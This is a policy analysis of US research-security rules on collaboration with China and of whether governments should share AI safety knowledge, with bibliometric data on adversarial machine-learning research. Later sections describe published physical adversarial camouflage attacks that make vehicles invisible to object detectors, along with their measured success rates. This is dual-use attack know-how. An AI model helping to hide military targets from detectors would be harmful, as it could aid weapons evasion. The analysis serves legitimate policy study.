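The NSF's change may matter more for AI because the NSF funds so much basic research. On 8 July 2026 it announced that its money could no longer support research in collaboration with institutions on various government lists. The restriction starts on 1 October, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* (2026). Senior researchers must certify compliance when they submit a proposal. Steptoe's *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks* (2026) warns of liability under the False Claims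 Act, which lets the government recover money from people who obtained it with false statements. The NSF previously tried to balance the risks of a collaboration against its benefits. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, which excerpts a report from the journal Science, describes the new policy as a ban on work with nearly all Chinese research institutions.

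None of these measures restricts access to published papers, and the NSF has made papers easier to get. The University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)* explains that researchers with awards from 22 January 2026 onwards must deposit their papers in a public repository at the time of publication, without the old option of a 12-month delay. This gives readers in Shanghai earlier access to American papers, although within the same year the NSF also moved to stop funding American work with co-authors there.

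The two policies are consistent if the danger lies mainly in contact between people. The Corson panel's evidence partly supports this, since most of the worrying incidents it saw involved visitors. But this defense of the 2026 rules implies that papers leave out much of what a rival wants, which makes it harder to call joint work between the two governments' testers redundant.

The committee's language often suggests that it is worried about the published papers themselves, as when it accuses China of having "systematically weaponized this openness". Its proposed law, the SAFE Research Act, would cut off federal science funding for researchers who collaborate with institutions that a foreign adversary controls and that pose a security risk, and it would require more disclosure. These rules would do little about any danger that comes from the papers themselves.

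### One robustness project, before and after

Suppose an American professor wants Air Force funding to study why painted patterns fool vehicle-detection models and how to train models that resist them. She has worked for years with a colleague at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

In the summer of 2025 his university is not on the Section 1286 list. She names him in the proposal, the Air Force reviews the risks, and the project can proceed. The two talk every week and swap unfinished code. One of his students notices that their best defence works only when the sun is high, which saves them three months. They don't need an export licence, because they mean to publish and have accepted no restrictions. The paper comes out under both names, with the code.

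In August 2026 she submits a similar proposal. His university is now on the list, so the Air Force must refuse the proposal if she names him, unless the assistant secretary grants a waiver. She takes his name out. The reviewers still check the co-authors of her papers from the past five years against the lists as they stand on the day of the review. Their 2024 paper therefore counts against her, although his university was not on the list when they wrote it. The Department of War will expect some measure to reduce the risk, which its officials choose case by case, but it says in the matrix that co-authorship should not be a basis for rejecting a proposal.

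If the ban stops a researcher from working with a colleague, she can still do the project without him and publish the paper and code. He can download both as soon as they appear, and so can anyone in the PLA. He misses the weekly calls, the failed versions and the chance to ask why she chose one test over another. How much that matters depends on the field. In materials science, where the CRSI study found its largest cluster of joint work, papers may not convey much of the skill involved. A machine-learning paper with working code conveys more of it, so the ban probably withholds less in machine learning than in the fields that prompted it.

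She has also lost something, because nobody told her about the sun. He can still attack her defence after she publishes it and report the flaw in his own paper, but that will take longer, and he may not bother. More generally, Philip Altbach, a scholar of higher education at Boston College, told Times Higher Education that links with Chinese research become more important to the United States as that research improves, and that the best policy is to keep the links and verify them.

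It is less clear whether she may still write to him. The matrix counts only research identified in a proposal as joint work with a listed institution. But the introduction to the Section 1286 list warns that collaborating with anyone at a listed institution may harm a researcher's eligibility for federal funding, and the University of Illinois has told its staff to use extreme caution even with informal collaborations. Given these warnings, many professors in her position would stop replying.

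The rules are weakest at controlling the knowledge that people take with them when they move. The House committee complained that the department did not scrutinise foreign students on its projects unless they counted as key personnel. If a professor's doctoral student graduates and takes a job at Fudan, the two can no longer work together on an NSF grant, as the University of Rochester tells its researchers. But by then the student has spent five years learning how the professor's laboratory finds flaws in a model. One proposed amendment to the 2026 defence act would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work with foreign entities of concern, according to Mayer Brown. It applied only to research on export-controlled items, and Congress did not enact it.

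## The case for governments sharing more than is published

The American rules of 2026 are based on the assumption that people pass on things in conversation that they leave out of their papers. Advocates of deliberate sharing agree, but they see this as a reason for governments to arrange some conversations themselves, on subjects where they want the rival to do better. For example, both countries would benefit if Chinese drones were less likely to mistake an American patrol boat for a target.

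### The lock on the bomb

The usual precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the code, which guards against thieves and against officers who act without orders. One early type was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code.

On 6 June 1962, in the White House's secret *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered the purchase of such devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. On 19 December the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, spoke at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor. The Michigan Daily (1962), the University of Michigan's student newspaper, reported the speech the next day. McNaughton described restraints that the United States could adopt on its own, including some meant to prevent an unauthorised or unintended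 firing. He distinguished administrative safeguards, which mean "you may not", from physical ones, which mean "you can not". One administrative safeguard required at least two responsible people to be present whenever a nuclear weapon was handled.

The symposium was public, so a Soviet diplomat could have learned about McNaughton's safeguards from a newspaper. Kennedy sent the symposium a telegram, and Senator Humphrey addressed its last general session the following day (Humphrey, 1962, *Regional Arms Control Agreements and the Economics of Disarmament*).

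Later accounts suggest that the United States gave away more than this. Bucknall and colleagues, who rely on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, write that it shared "basic designs" for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. RAND also describes the episode as sharing technology. But the story in The Michigan Daily contains no design, does not name the locks and mentions no appeal to Moscow to copy them. A short news story leaves out much of a speech, and American officials may also have explained the locks to Soviet officials in private. Still, the speech as reported made public only the idea that a weapon can have a physical barrier as well as rules.

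Kennedy's order, which showed how widely the United States meant to fit the locks to nuclear weapons, stayed secret. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were also simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

It is uncertain how much the Soviet Union did with this. RAND calls the cooperation successful, but neither it nor Bucknall and colleagues identify a Soviet lock that existed because of American advice. Moscow also had its own reasons to tighten control. The Cuban missile crisis had ended only weeks before the speech, and it influenced the Warsaw Pact's nuclear command arrangements of the mid-1960s. So even a Soviet lock from those years would not prove that McNaughton had persuaded anyone.

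The precedent is good evidence that a government may want its enemy's weapons to be safer, even just after a crisis that could have ended in nuclear war. But it does little to show that a private channel achieves more than publication, because the part of the story with a clear date and place is a public speech. If McNaughton meant the Soviets to hear him, he was deliberately sharing information by making it public.

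The later nuclear exchanges are closer to what advocates want for AI. Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that after the political opening of the early 1970s, China was a latecomer to nuclear work and eager to learn, while the United States led in every area and was eager to resume contacts. Between 1994 and 1999, American and Chinese nuclear scientists worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on ways to verify disarmament. They agreed beforehand what they could discuss and kept to procedures and general techniques rather than weapon designs. The exchange ended the same year a congressional committee published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets.

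The two countries tried again, and in about 2016 they opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official work in this area, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit. In July 2026 NTI helped bring unofficial experts from both countries to the same centre. A serious weakness of government channels is that they can close for reasons unrelated to their usefulness, whereas a published testing manual stays online during a diplomatic crisis.

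### What a reader cannot get from a manual

A government can help a rival's testers in at least five ways that the text of a published method does not. It can confirm that it relies on the method, pick out what matters, answer questions, make sure each side knows that the other knows, and report failures. Some of these need a government channel much less than others.

Confirmation matters because researchers publish many more defences than anyone uses. Suppose researchers have published twenty ways to train a drone's model against painted turrets. A Chinese engineer who has read all twenty papers still does not know which of the methods, if any, American testers trust. One sentence from the Pentagon could save the engineer a year of work, but the Pentagon could say it in a public speech, much as McNaughton told a public audience about the two-person rule. A public statement may even be more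 believable, because members of Congress and contractors might notice if it were false, whereas a government could lie in private to steer its rival towards a weak defence.

Governments also have a reason to say nothing, because confirming a safeguard can help a rival get past it. Knowing that American warheads had locks brought a Soviet officer no closer to opening one, but a Chinese officer who knows which defence an American drone uses can start designing paint to defeat it. It is therefore much safer for governments to confirm procedures, such as who must approve a strike, than to confirm the defences inside a model.

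Picking out the papers that matter is easier to do in public. The rival's analysts have more papers than they can read, so a short list of the ones that experienced testers found useful would help them. Any testing office could post such a list. It might prefer not to, since every other army would get the list too. That is a reason to choose who receives it, but it doesn't show that the recipient would learn less from a document.

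Reading a manual doesn't give people a chance to ask why a threshold was set at 90 per cent and not 80, and that chance matters more as the technology gets more complicated. When American and British engineers taught other countries to build ground stations for the Intelsat satellite network, which began in 1964, the teaching had to become more of a conversation as the equipment grew more complex. Civilian researchers can answer many questions about civilian methods, and American and Chinese researchers who write papers together already do. Only military testers can explain what went wrong in a military trial, but they may not want to, and American law limits what they may tell a foreign government. Asking questions also reveals information. A Chinese tester who asks how to find vehicles through smoke has told the Americans something about Chinese drones, so both sides may ask only questions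 that are too bland to be useful.

A government can publish a safety rule and still not know whether its rival has read it, and the rival can read the rule and still doubt that it is followed. Suppose American naval drones that lose their radio link always climb and fly home, and the US Navy publishes this rule so that nobody mistakes the climb for the start of an attack. A Chinese captain may well have read it. But an American commander who isn't sure of that has to allow for a captain who hasn't, and may keep the drones well away from Chinese ships. Even a captain who has read the rule may doubt that the Americans follow it.

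An acknowledgement from Beijing would remove the commander's doubt, at least if Beijing also passed the rule on to its captains. The acknowledgement could be public, as the two countries' agreement on human control of nuclear weapons was. A public document can create this kind of knowledge provided both governments stand behind it, but a manual has the commitment of only one.

Failure reports depend most on a direct channel, partly because they are urgent and partly because they contain information that nobody has published and perhaps nobody ever will. Bucknall and colleagues observe that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that journalists do not hear about. Governments would first have to agree what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, and who tells whom what. One model for the channel is the pair of nuclear risk reduction centres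 that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up in their capitals, a much weaker version of the joint crisis centre that three American senators had proposed in 1982. No such arrangement guarantees candour, because a general whose drone has just hit a foreign ship has good reasons to keep quiet or blame the ship's crew.

### Which safety work carries the least risk

If governments do share more, they have to choose subjects. The most detailed guide is the April 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues, which considers AI safety research in general rather than weapons. It sets out four risks of cooperating with a rival:

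- The joint work might push forward the most advanced AI anywhere, including its dangerous abilities.
- It might improve the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It might expose secrets about some other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It might give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then discuss these risks for four areas of work. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure means shared computers and software tools. Evaluation means testing what a system can do and how safely it does it.

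| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, though some methods may reveal unknown properties of a model | Avoidable if both sides check only agreed claims | Possible, especially when inspectors see hardware | Backdoors that let a cheat pass |
| Protocols | Little risk when they codify existing knowledge | Minimal where both sides already know the content | None necessarily | No direct access to systems, but states may bend the rules their way |
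| Infrastructure | Possible, since general tools have many uses | Less likely, since partners can see how others use it | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, and backdoors |
| Evaluation | Unlikely directly | Possible, since tricks for drawing out a model's best performance also improve it | Depends on the subject | Small for shared test questions, larger for joint trials |

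Verification and protocols turn out to be the less challenging areas. The case for verification rests on the difference between confirming a claim and discovering something new. Suppose China declares that every drone of a certain type passed 500 flights in snow before it entered service. An American evaluation would reveal how often the drone missed its targets, which China would want to hide. A verification method would ideally let Americans confirm that the 500 flights took place and that the drone met China's own threshold, without showing them anything else.

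Arms control offers a model of this restraint in the Open Skies Treaty. It lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but the sensors have a fixed resolution known in advance to everyone. The host country may inspect the aircraft before it takes off, or insist on supplying its own. Inspectors of AI would need similar limits, because a visit to count the chips in a data centre could also reveal how its owners guard it.

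Protocols rank as low-risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. The sceptic can therefore object that sharing them is redundant. Bucknall and colleagues compare risks and leave the benefits for later research, so their ranking cannot answer that objection. A ranking by risk alone will tend to favour subjects on which the two sides have little to tell each other.

Verification avoids this difficulty. A government can publish a method for checking snow trials, but it cannot check its rival's trials without the rival's consent, and the rival will not accept a "pass" from a method it distrusts. Both sides are more likely to trust the results if both help build the method. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools as open-source software and paying outsiders who find flaws, so that a hidden backdoor is more likely to be discovered.

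Much of this was still only planned when they wrote. They called methods for mathematically proving that a machine-learning system meets its specification "severely underdeveloped", and inadequate for language models and open-ended situations where safety is at stake. Methods for verifying how much computing power someone has used were also at an early stage. The low risk is a good reason to start with verification, but the two governments would have to do joint research before either had much to inspect.

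### Seatbelts and brakes

RAND's objection uses the same example. The United States was willing to explain permissive action links to the Soviet Union but did not share them with Pakistan, partly because American policymakers feared that firmer control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. The locks might have made the region more dangerous even though each weapon was safer. AI safety measures, like seatbelts and brakes, could similarly help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously".

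The problem begins earlier with AI, because some safety methods directly improve the product. RAND gives the example of training on human feedback, which can teach a model to respect freedom and equality, or to follow Communist Party ideology. A developer can also use a test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks to train a model to be better at them. Research into how models work internally, which scientists pursue largely to make AI safer, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These are particularly useful to Chinese developers, because export controls limit the chips they can buy.

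RAND expects that more trustworthy AI will be used for more important jobs, including military ones. China could become a stronger competitor. China could also use slightly safer but still unreliable systems where a mistake could start a crisis, or have an accident large enough to affect other countries.

Part of this objection applies to open publication at least as much as to governments. Companies and universities have described training on human feedback in open papers, so an official who explains the basic method in Beijing adds almost nothing to China's abilities. The remaining risk comes from new insights and practical help. The worry about seatbelts applies to anything that improves the rival's assurance, so it grows with the value of what is shared. Joint trials would raise this worry only if they taught Chinese testers something.

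Safety advice can do more harm than good if it leads a military to fly more drones. Suppose an air force flies 100 drones, each with a 4 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, so it can expect four accidents. American advice halves the chance to 2 per cent. The air force can then expect two accidents if it still flies 100 drones, but six if its generals now trust the drones and fly 300. The advice reduces accidents only if the fleet grows by a smaller factor than the risk per drone falls, so here the fleet must stay below 200. RAND does not estimate how much fielding would grow, and the objection can't be decided without some idea of that.

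Better tests will put more drones in the air if the PLA's generals are hesitating because they don't trust the tests they have, but will mainly reduce accidents if the generals mean to field the drones anyway. Lim's reading of PLA Daily, that the leadership turned to AI because it distrusts its own commanders, suggests that some systems will go into service whatever the testers think. That would favour sharing, though newspaper articles are weak evidence on which to base a policy. The lock is also a poor precedent for judging the risk that better assurance makes a drone deadlier, because a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

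Another reply is to share only what doesn't improve the weapon, and RAND largely accepts this. It recommends talks on risk management, incident reporting, "red lines" beyond which a system's abilities or behaviour should cause alarm, and the experience of running a safety institute. It thinks the United States could gain too. All three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing the idea. RAND also argues that contact between experts now could make more ambitious cooperation easier later. In its account, a history of engagement helped with the Soviet Union, and the lack of one impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan over the locks.

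RAND therefore agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols, and differs mostly over how much technical work to attempt. Verification is technical, so RAND's caution would count against some of it. RAND also sees risks in the non-technical topics, since some of them could encourage militaries to take more chances. An alert channel would not help a Chinese drone find a tank, but a general who expects a quick message to Washington to smooth over an accident may be more willing to fly the drone near American ships.

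## How much adversarial machine-learning research comes from China and its military

China now publishes more than the United States does in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which counts English-language papers by topic and country, attributes 27 per cent of the field's papers from 2019 to 2024 to China and 18 per cent to the United States. Yet in all three views, safety knowledge flows mainly from the United States to China, and the disagreement is over whether too much or too little of it flows.

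| Country | Papers, 2019–2024 | Growth | Citations per paper | Papers in the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | +105% | 25.9 | 1,084 |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 43.3 | 854 |
| India | 3,848 | +395% | 11.7 | 181 |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | +23% | 35.0 | 218 |
| Australia | 1,013 | +89% | 39.8 | 201 |
| Singapore | 641 | +119% | 44.9 | 139 |

American papers are still cited more, although China publishes many more papers. Multiplying each country's number of papers by its average citations per paper gives about 263,000 citations for the United States and 233,000 for China. Part of this gap arises because China's output has grown fast and newer papers have had less time to collect citations.

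The last column comes from a second set of ETO figures, which has the same headings as the first but is about a tenth the size. That fits an option, described in ETO's *Documentation*, to show only the most-cited 10 per cent of each year's papers. About 12 per cent of China's papers and 14 per cent of America's are in this group, but the American ones average 226 citations and the Chinese ones 129. The remaining papers average about 13 citations for the United States and 12 for China. The American lead in citations therefore comes almost entirely from fewer than 900 well-known papers, which anyone in China can already read.

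The Chinese Academy of Sciences has the most papers of any organisation, with 545, followed by Tsinghua University with 384. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which the Pentagon put on its Section 1286 list in July, is fifth with 285. Nine of the top ten organisations are Chinese and the other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, so American work must be spread over many institutions. American and Chinese companies are more evenly matched. Microsoft leads with 140 papers, followed by Tencent with 128 and Alibaba with 125.

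Restricting American papers would deny the PLA little in this field. If American researchers stopped publishing, Chinese readers would still get roughly four-fifths of the field's English-language papers, many of them by other researchers in China, though they might miss the next very influential one.

### How much the counts can bear

ETO counts a paper once for every country where one of its authors works, so a paper by a professor in Boston and a colleague in Shanghai adds one to both the American and Chinese totals. It counts organisations the same way. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, third on the list with 355 papers, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is first. A paper whose author lists both adds one to each total.

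The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, instead divides the credit for each paper among its authors, so each author of a five-author paper gets a fifth. ASPI (2024) counts only the most-cited tenth of papers in Web of Science, a commercial database. For 2019 to 2023, it puts China's share of high-impact work on "adversarial AI" at 31.1 per cent and the American share at 19.5 per cent. ETO's shares for its most-cited tenth are 32 per cent for China and 26 per cent for the United States. China's share is nearly the same in both counts, but the American share is clearly lower in ASPI's. Dividing the credit would have this effect if Americans wrote more of their best papers with foreign co-authors than Chinese researchers did. The different databases and years may also explain some of the gap.

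ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies top 10 country snapshot* (2023) still put the combined share of the United States, Britain and Australia in this field ahead of China's. On the 2024 figures, the three countries' combined share is at most 30.1 per cent, and reaching that would require Britain and Australia to rank third and fourth. ASPI improved its search terms between the two sets of figures, so some of the change may not be real. Its latest update, covering 2021 to 2025, ranks China first in 69 of 74 technologies, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*.

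Deciding which papers belong to the field also introduces errors. ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying database of more than 280 million articles explains that, for narrow topics, ETO compares each paper with a Wikipedia article on the topic instead of relying on keywords. Software converts both texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. This works well in bulk but misjudges some individual papers. For example, it may include work on generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two models against each other and usually have nothing to do with fooling a drone.

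About a fifth of the articles in the database have no author information, and ETO cannot assign a country to 28 per cent of the organisations. Papers with no known country count only towards the world total. ETO also warns that its data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete, so the 9 per cent American decline may not be real. But the same gap would affect Chinese papers, and China's output still doubled. ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* adds that companies such as Google and Microsoft may keep much of their security research private or publish it on their own websites, which would lower the American total.

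The biggest omission is work in Chinese. ETO counts only papers with an English title or abstract, and it has lost access to many journals published only in China. It therefore advises particular caution with figures for Chinese organisations. The undercount may be modest for a university like Tsinghua, since the field's leading conferences work in English, but it could be very large for the Chinese military.

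### Who counts as military

The strictest test of military affiliation is whether an author names part of the PLA as an employer. *China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019) lists 52 PLA institutions. But many civilian universities also do defence work. The Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of universities under the industry ministry, are the closest to the military. They spend about half their research money on defence, and just under 30 per cent of their graduates who find jobs go into the defence sector.

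A wider definition would add the 61 universities that China's defence industry agency has agreed to help build up, including Tsinghua and Peking. CETC, a state-owned defence electronics company, helps supervise Xidian University and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC). At least four of ETO's top ten organisations count as military under this wider definition, compared with none under the strict one.

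The strict test is the right one for judging what the PLA's own people know, because a computer scientist at Tsinghua who studies image classifiers may never have met an officer, although the PLA could presumably ask for help. Below, "military author" means someone who lists a PLA institution as an affiliation, and "defence-linked" describes universities with formal defence ties.

Murdick, Chou and colleagues (2021) at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the parent of ETO, used a test almost this strict in *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*, but included two police forces. They searched for AI papers from 2010 to 2019 in CNKI, China's largest database of academic papers, and in other, mostly English-language sources. They counted a paper if at least one author claimed a direct affiliation with the PLA, the People's Armed Police or the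 Ministry of Public Security.

One study found 51,602 AI papers that appeared only in CNKI, 93 per cent of the total, and 3,734 that appeared elsewhere. PLA authors contributed to 94 per cent of the AI papers in CNKI. The security forces were publishing less overall by the end of the decade, but their AI output grew by about 18 per cent a year from 2017 to 2019.

Murdick and colleagues then examined the 13,093 papers in clusters of closely related AI research. Computer vision was the largest specific subject, with 5,503 papers, compared with 546 on robotics and 383 on language. The vision papers covered tasks similar to the tank-finding drone's, such as detecting targets, recognising vehicles and tracking moving objects. The study does not count adversarial machine-learning papers separately, so it shows that many PLA researchers had a reason to care about painted turrets, but not how many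 studied them.

These figures are out of date. A follow-up by CSET extended the count to 2020 and found the same preference for publishing in Chinese, although PLA universities had been publishing more AI papers in English-language venues since 2017. By 2018, the Seven Sons had already switched to publishing slightly more AI papers outside CNKI than in it. No comparable count covers later years, and one would be hard to produce because ETO and many other organisations outside China can no longer get the Chinese sources used for the first. RAND (2026) read more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA ties, published between January 2024 and July 2025, to learn about the PLA's plans and problems, not to measure its output.

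In the 2010s, China's security forces published about 14 AI papers only in Chinese for every one that appeared elsewhere. The ratio is probably lower in adversarial machine learning today. Even if it is only two to one, ETO's English-language figures miss most of what the Chinese military publishes in the field, and so do American readers who can't get the Chinese journals.

### Cover names

Counts of English-language papers include some Chinese military authors under civilian-sounding affiliations. *Picking flowers, making honey* (Joske 2018) investigated Chinese military scientists who worked at foreign universities and found several who named an institute that seemed not to exist. Authors who gave their affiliation as the "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute" had published more than 1,300 papers. Nearly all of those Joske sampled worked at the PLA Information Engineering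 University, which trains signals intelligence officers. Nearly 300 more papers came from the "Zhengzhou Institute of Surveying and Mapping", a real military institute until the same university absorbed it in 1999. Missile researchers at the Rocket Force Engineering University used the name "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology".

The disguise was often easy to see through. One journal article listed the first author's employer as the PLA university in the Chinese text and as the Zhengzhou institute in the English abstract. A database that collects English affiliations would therefore record a military author as a civilian. In 2015 Norway expelled a "Xi'an" institute researcher over work relevant to hypersonic missiles. A paper he published soon afterwards gave his affiliation as the Rocket Force university in Chinese and the cover institute in English.

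Of the more than 2,500 PLA scientists who had gone abroad since 2007, most were apparently open about where they worked, and Joske found two dozen new cases of concealment. At a conference in Sydney in 2015, nine of the 40 Chinese military scientists listed as presenting papers claimed to be from the surveying institute, while most of the others named a PLA university or an arms manufacturer. Researchers from a single institution, the PLA Information Engineering University, used both its real name and a cover name at the same events.

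These examples are at least eight years old, and none concerns adversarial machine learning. But one invented institute alone accounted for 1,300 papers, so a search for only "PLA" and the official names of its universities will give too low a count.

### How many of the papers are military

Nobody appears to have directly counted military authors in adversarial machine learning. No PLA institution is in the top ten of ETO's list of organisations, and Wuhan University is tenth with 204 papers, so no PLA institution can have more than 204 under one name. CSET's follow-up study counted 37 universities that the PLA runs.

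| Authors included | Fewest possible papers | Most possible papers |
|---|---|---|
| PLA universities | 0, since none is in the top ten | 37 × 204 = 7,548 |
| Tsinghua, Peking, Xidian and UESTC | 384, if Tsinghua is on every paper | 384 + 218 + 227 + 219 = 1,048 |

PLA universities account for between 0 and 84 per cent of China's papers, a range too wide to be of much use. Using Joske's 52 PLA institutions would raise the maximum to 10,608 papers, more than China's whole output. The four defence-linked universities account for between 4 and 12 per cent. Counting all 61 universities with defence agreements would give at least the same 384 papers, and perhaps several times as many.

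The older study gives a better idea of scale. China's security forces published 3,734 AI papers outside CNKI in ten years, about 370 a year, on every branch of AI. If they tripled that rate after 2018 and one paper in ten dealt with adversarial machine learning, they would have written about 670 papers in the field from 2019 to 2024, or 7 to 8 per cent of China's total. Both assumptions are guesses, and the second is probably generous, but a figure in the hundreds is much more plausible than one in the thousands. Most of China's English-language work in this field is almost certainly civilian in the strict sense.

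### What a byline proves

If a lecturer at a PLA university publishes a new pattern for hiding tanks from image models and cites 30 earlier papers, the lecturer clearly had access to those papers, noticed them and understood them well enough to add something. For that one person, three of the four steps between publication and military use are complete. The new paper also shows that PLA researchers can follow the open literature, at least at that university.

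Readers can't judge the fourth step from the byline. The engineers who build the PLA's drones may work for a state-owned company in another province and never read the paper. The officers who accept the drones may not test them against painted turrets. Military lecturers, like civilian ones, need publications for their careers, so an army can employ many people who publish on robustness while its weapons remain easy to fool.

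Civilian papers are even weaker evidence, though people can carry knowledge into the military. Zhejiang University is fourth on ETO's list, with 341 papers. The Record's *Chinese universities connected to known APTs are conducting AI/ML cybersecurity research*, which summarises another CSET report, says that Zhejiang's researchers study how to corrupt a model's training data or hide a backdoor in the model. It also says that many of China's military hackers came from the university.

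The people closest to real weapons may publish the least, so a lack of papers is not evidence of ignorance. CSET found 51 machine-learning papers from the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, 49 of them about medicine. The university may work on top-secret projects, and CSET suspected that it was doing unpublished research on AI and cybersecurity. CSET also found no English-language AI papers up to 2020 from the PLA's Equipment Development Department or its Strategic Support Force, although both were supposed to be driving the PLA's adoption of AI.

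Purchases are a better guide than journal articles to what the PLA uses, because a contract shows that it wanted something enough to pay for it. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines 2,857 of the PLA's own notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. Of the 15 that won the most, 11 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. One notice for software that tests a drone's model against painted vehicles would be stronger evidence that the PLA uses robustness research than another hundred papers from its universities.

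## Whether published attacks on vision systems are useful to a military

A few researchers have put adversarial patterns on real vehicles and tested them outdoors with cameras. These tests give some direct evidence of whether research on adversarial machine learning would help an army hide a tank, which a count of papers does not show. One of the tests came from an institute that belongs to China's missile force.

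The software under attack is an object detector, which draws a box around each thing it recognises in a picture and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The operator sets a minimum score, and the software discards every box below it. If the minimum is 0.25 and a patterned surface lowers a tank's score from 0.90 to 0.20, the tank disappears from the output, although a person looking at the picture would still see it.

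A pattern on a tank can fool a detector because the detector learned to recognise tanks by whichever edges, colours and textures went with the label "tank" in its training pictures. Many of those cues are on the vehicle's surface, and a pattern that disturbs enough of them can outweigh the outline a person would go by. Detectors trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar cues, so a pattern made to fool one often works to some extent on another.

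An attack's effect usually weakens outdoors. In a simulator, the researcher controls the light, the colours and the exact shape of the vehicle. On a real vehicle, the printer cannot match every colour on the screen, sunlight and shadow change what the camera records, distance blurs fine detail, and the pattern does not cover the wheels or windows. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) reports that existing methods do not perform well in the physical world, and attributes this partly to training images that do not look real enough.

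### From a US Army laboratory to the Rocket Force

Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019), in *CAMOU*, used a simulator to search for a camouflage that would hide vehicles from detectors. In simulation, the camouflage they found hid vehicles in many of the test cases and still worked with other vehicles, surroundings and detectors. The US Army Research Laboratory took part in the project, according to Chen (2022), in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*.

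Chinese military researchers soon improved on CAMOU, which repeated one small pattern across a car. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, covered the car's whole body instead. Seven of the eight authors listed the PLA's Academy of Military Science as their employer, and the eighth was at Zhejiang University. An American AI society published the paper in 2022, and the team made its code available to anyone.

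In simulation, YOLOv5, a popular free detector, correctly found the plain car in 92 per cent of the test pictures, the car with CAMOU's pattern in 74 per cent and the car with FCA's in 32 per cent. For a physical test, Wang and colleagues stuck printed patterns on a toy car and photographed it 144 times. YOLOv5 found the plain toy every time, the toy with CAMOU's pattern 72 per cent of the time and the toy with FCA's 65 per cent. For YOLOv5, the lead of FCA, the Chinese method, over CAMOU, the American one, shrank from 42 points in simulation to 7 in the physical test. Faster R-CNN, an older detector, still found FCA's toy much less often than CAMOU's.

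The third paper, *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* (Di, Cai and colleagues, 2026), moved to a full-sized car. The researchers cite both CAMOU and FCA, and say theirs is the first published attempt to measure full-coverage camouflage on a real vehicle. They give their affiliation as the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology, so the Rocket Force university's cover name was still in use this year. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024) lists the alias. The Department of War's Section 1286 list names only the university, so an American professor who searched it for the institute would find nothing.

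This line of papers is unusually good evidence that the PLA's researchers read and understand open American work. Wang and colleagues reproduced the CAMOU camouflage for their toy car, which takes more understanding than citing it. The papers are weaker evidence that the researchers needed the American work. They took their training pictures from another team's 2021 paper, used a free simulator and a free detector, and compared their results with several other published methods besides CAMOU. If the US Army Research Laboratory had kept its work secret, they would have had one fewer method to compare with FCA.

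Other PLA researchers work on the same problem. *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* (Duan, Chen and colleagues) has co-authors from two PLA universities and an institute of CETC, the defence electronics company. The byline shows university researchers working with a firm that supplies the military, a link that readers of academic papers usually have to guess at.

The US Army also still publishes such research. Its research laboratory funded and co-wrote *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the Xi'an paper. Fang and colleagues edited photographs to make vehicles look like their surroundings. On aerial pictures of New Zealand, the edits cut one detector's score for finding cars from 98 to 18 out of 100. For a physical test, they projected the edited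 images onto 3D-printed models and photographed them with a phone. The detector's confidence clearly fell, but the laboratory setup was very different from field conditions, so the Chinese paper is more informative in this respect.

### The wrapped Peugeot

Di and colleagues covered a Peugeot 307 in printed matte film. They photographed it before and after from all sides, at two distances and from a rooftop about two storeys up, and ran the pictures through six public detectors. The table gives the miss rate, the percentage of cases in which the detector failed to find the car, without and with the camouflage.

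| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8 → 59.5 | 31.6 → 19.8 | 3.9 → 17.0 |
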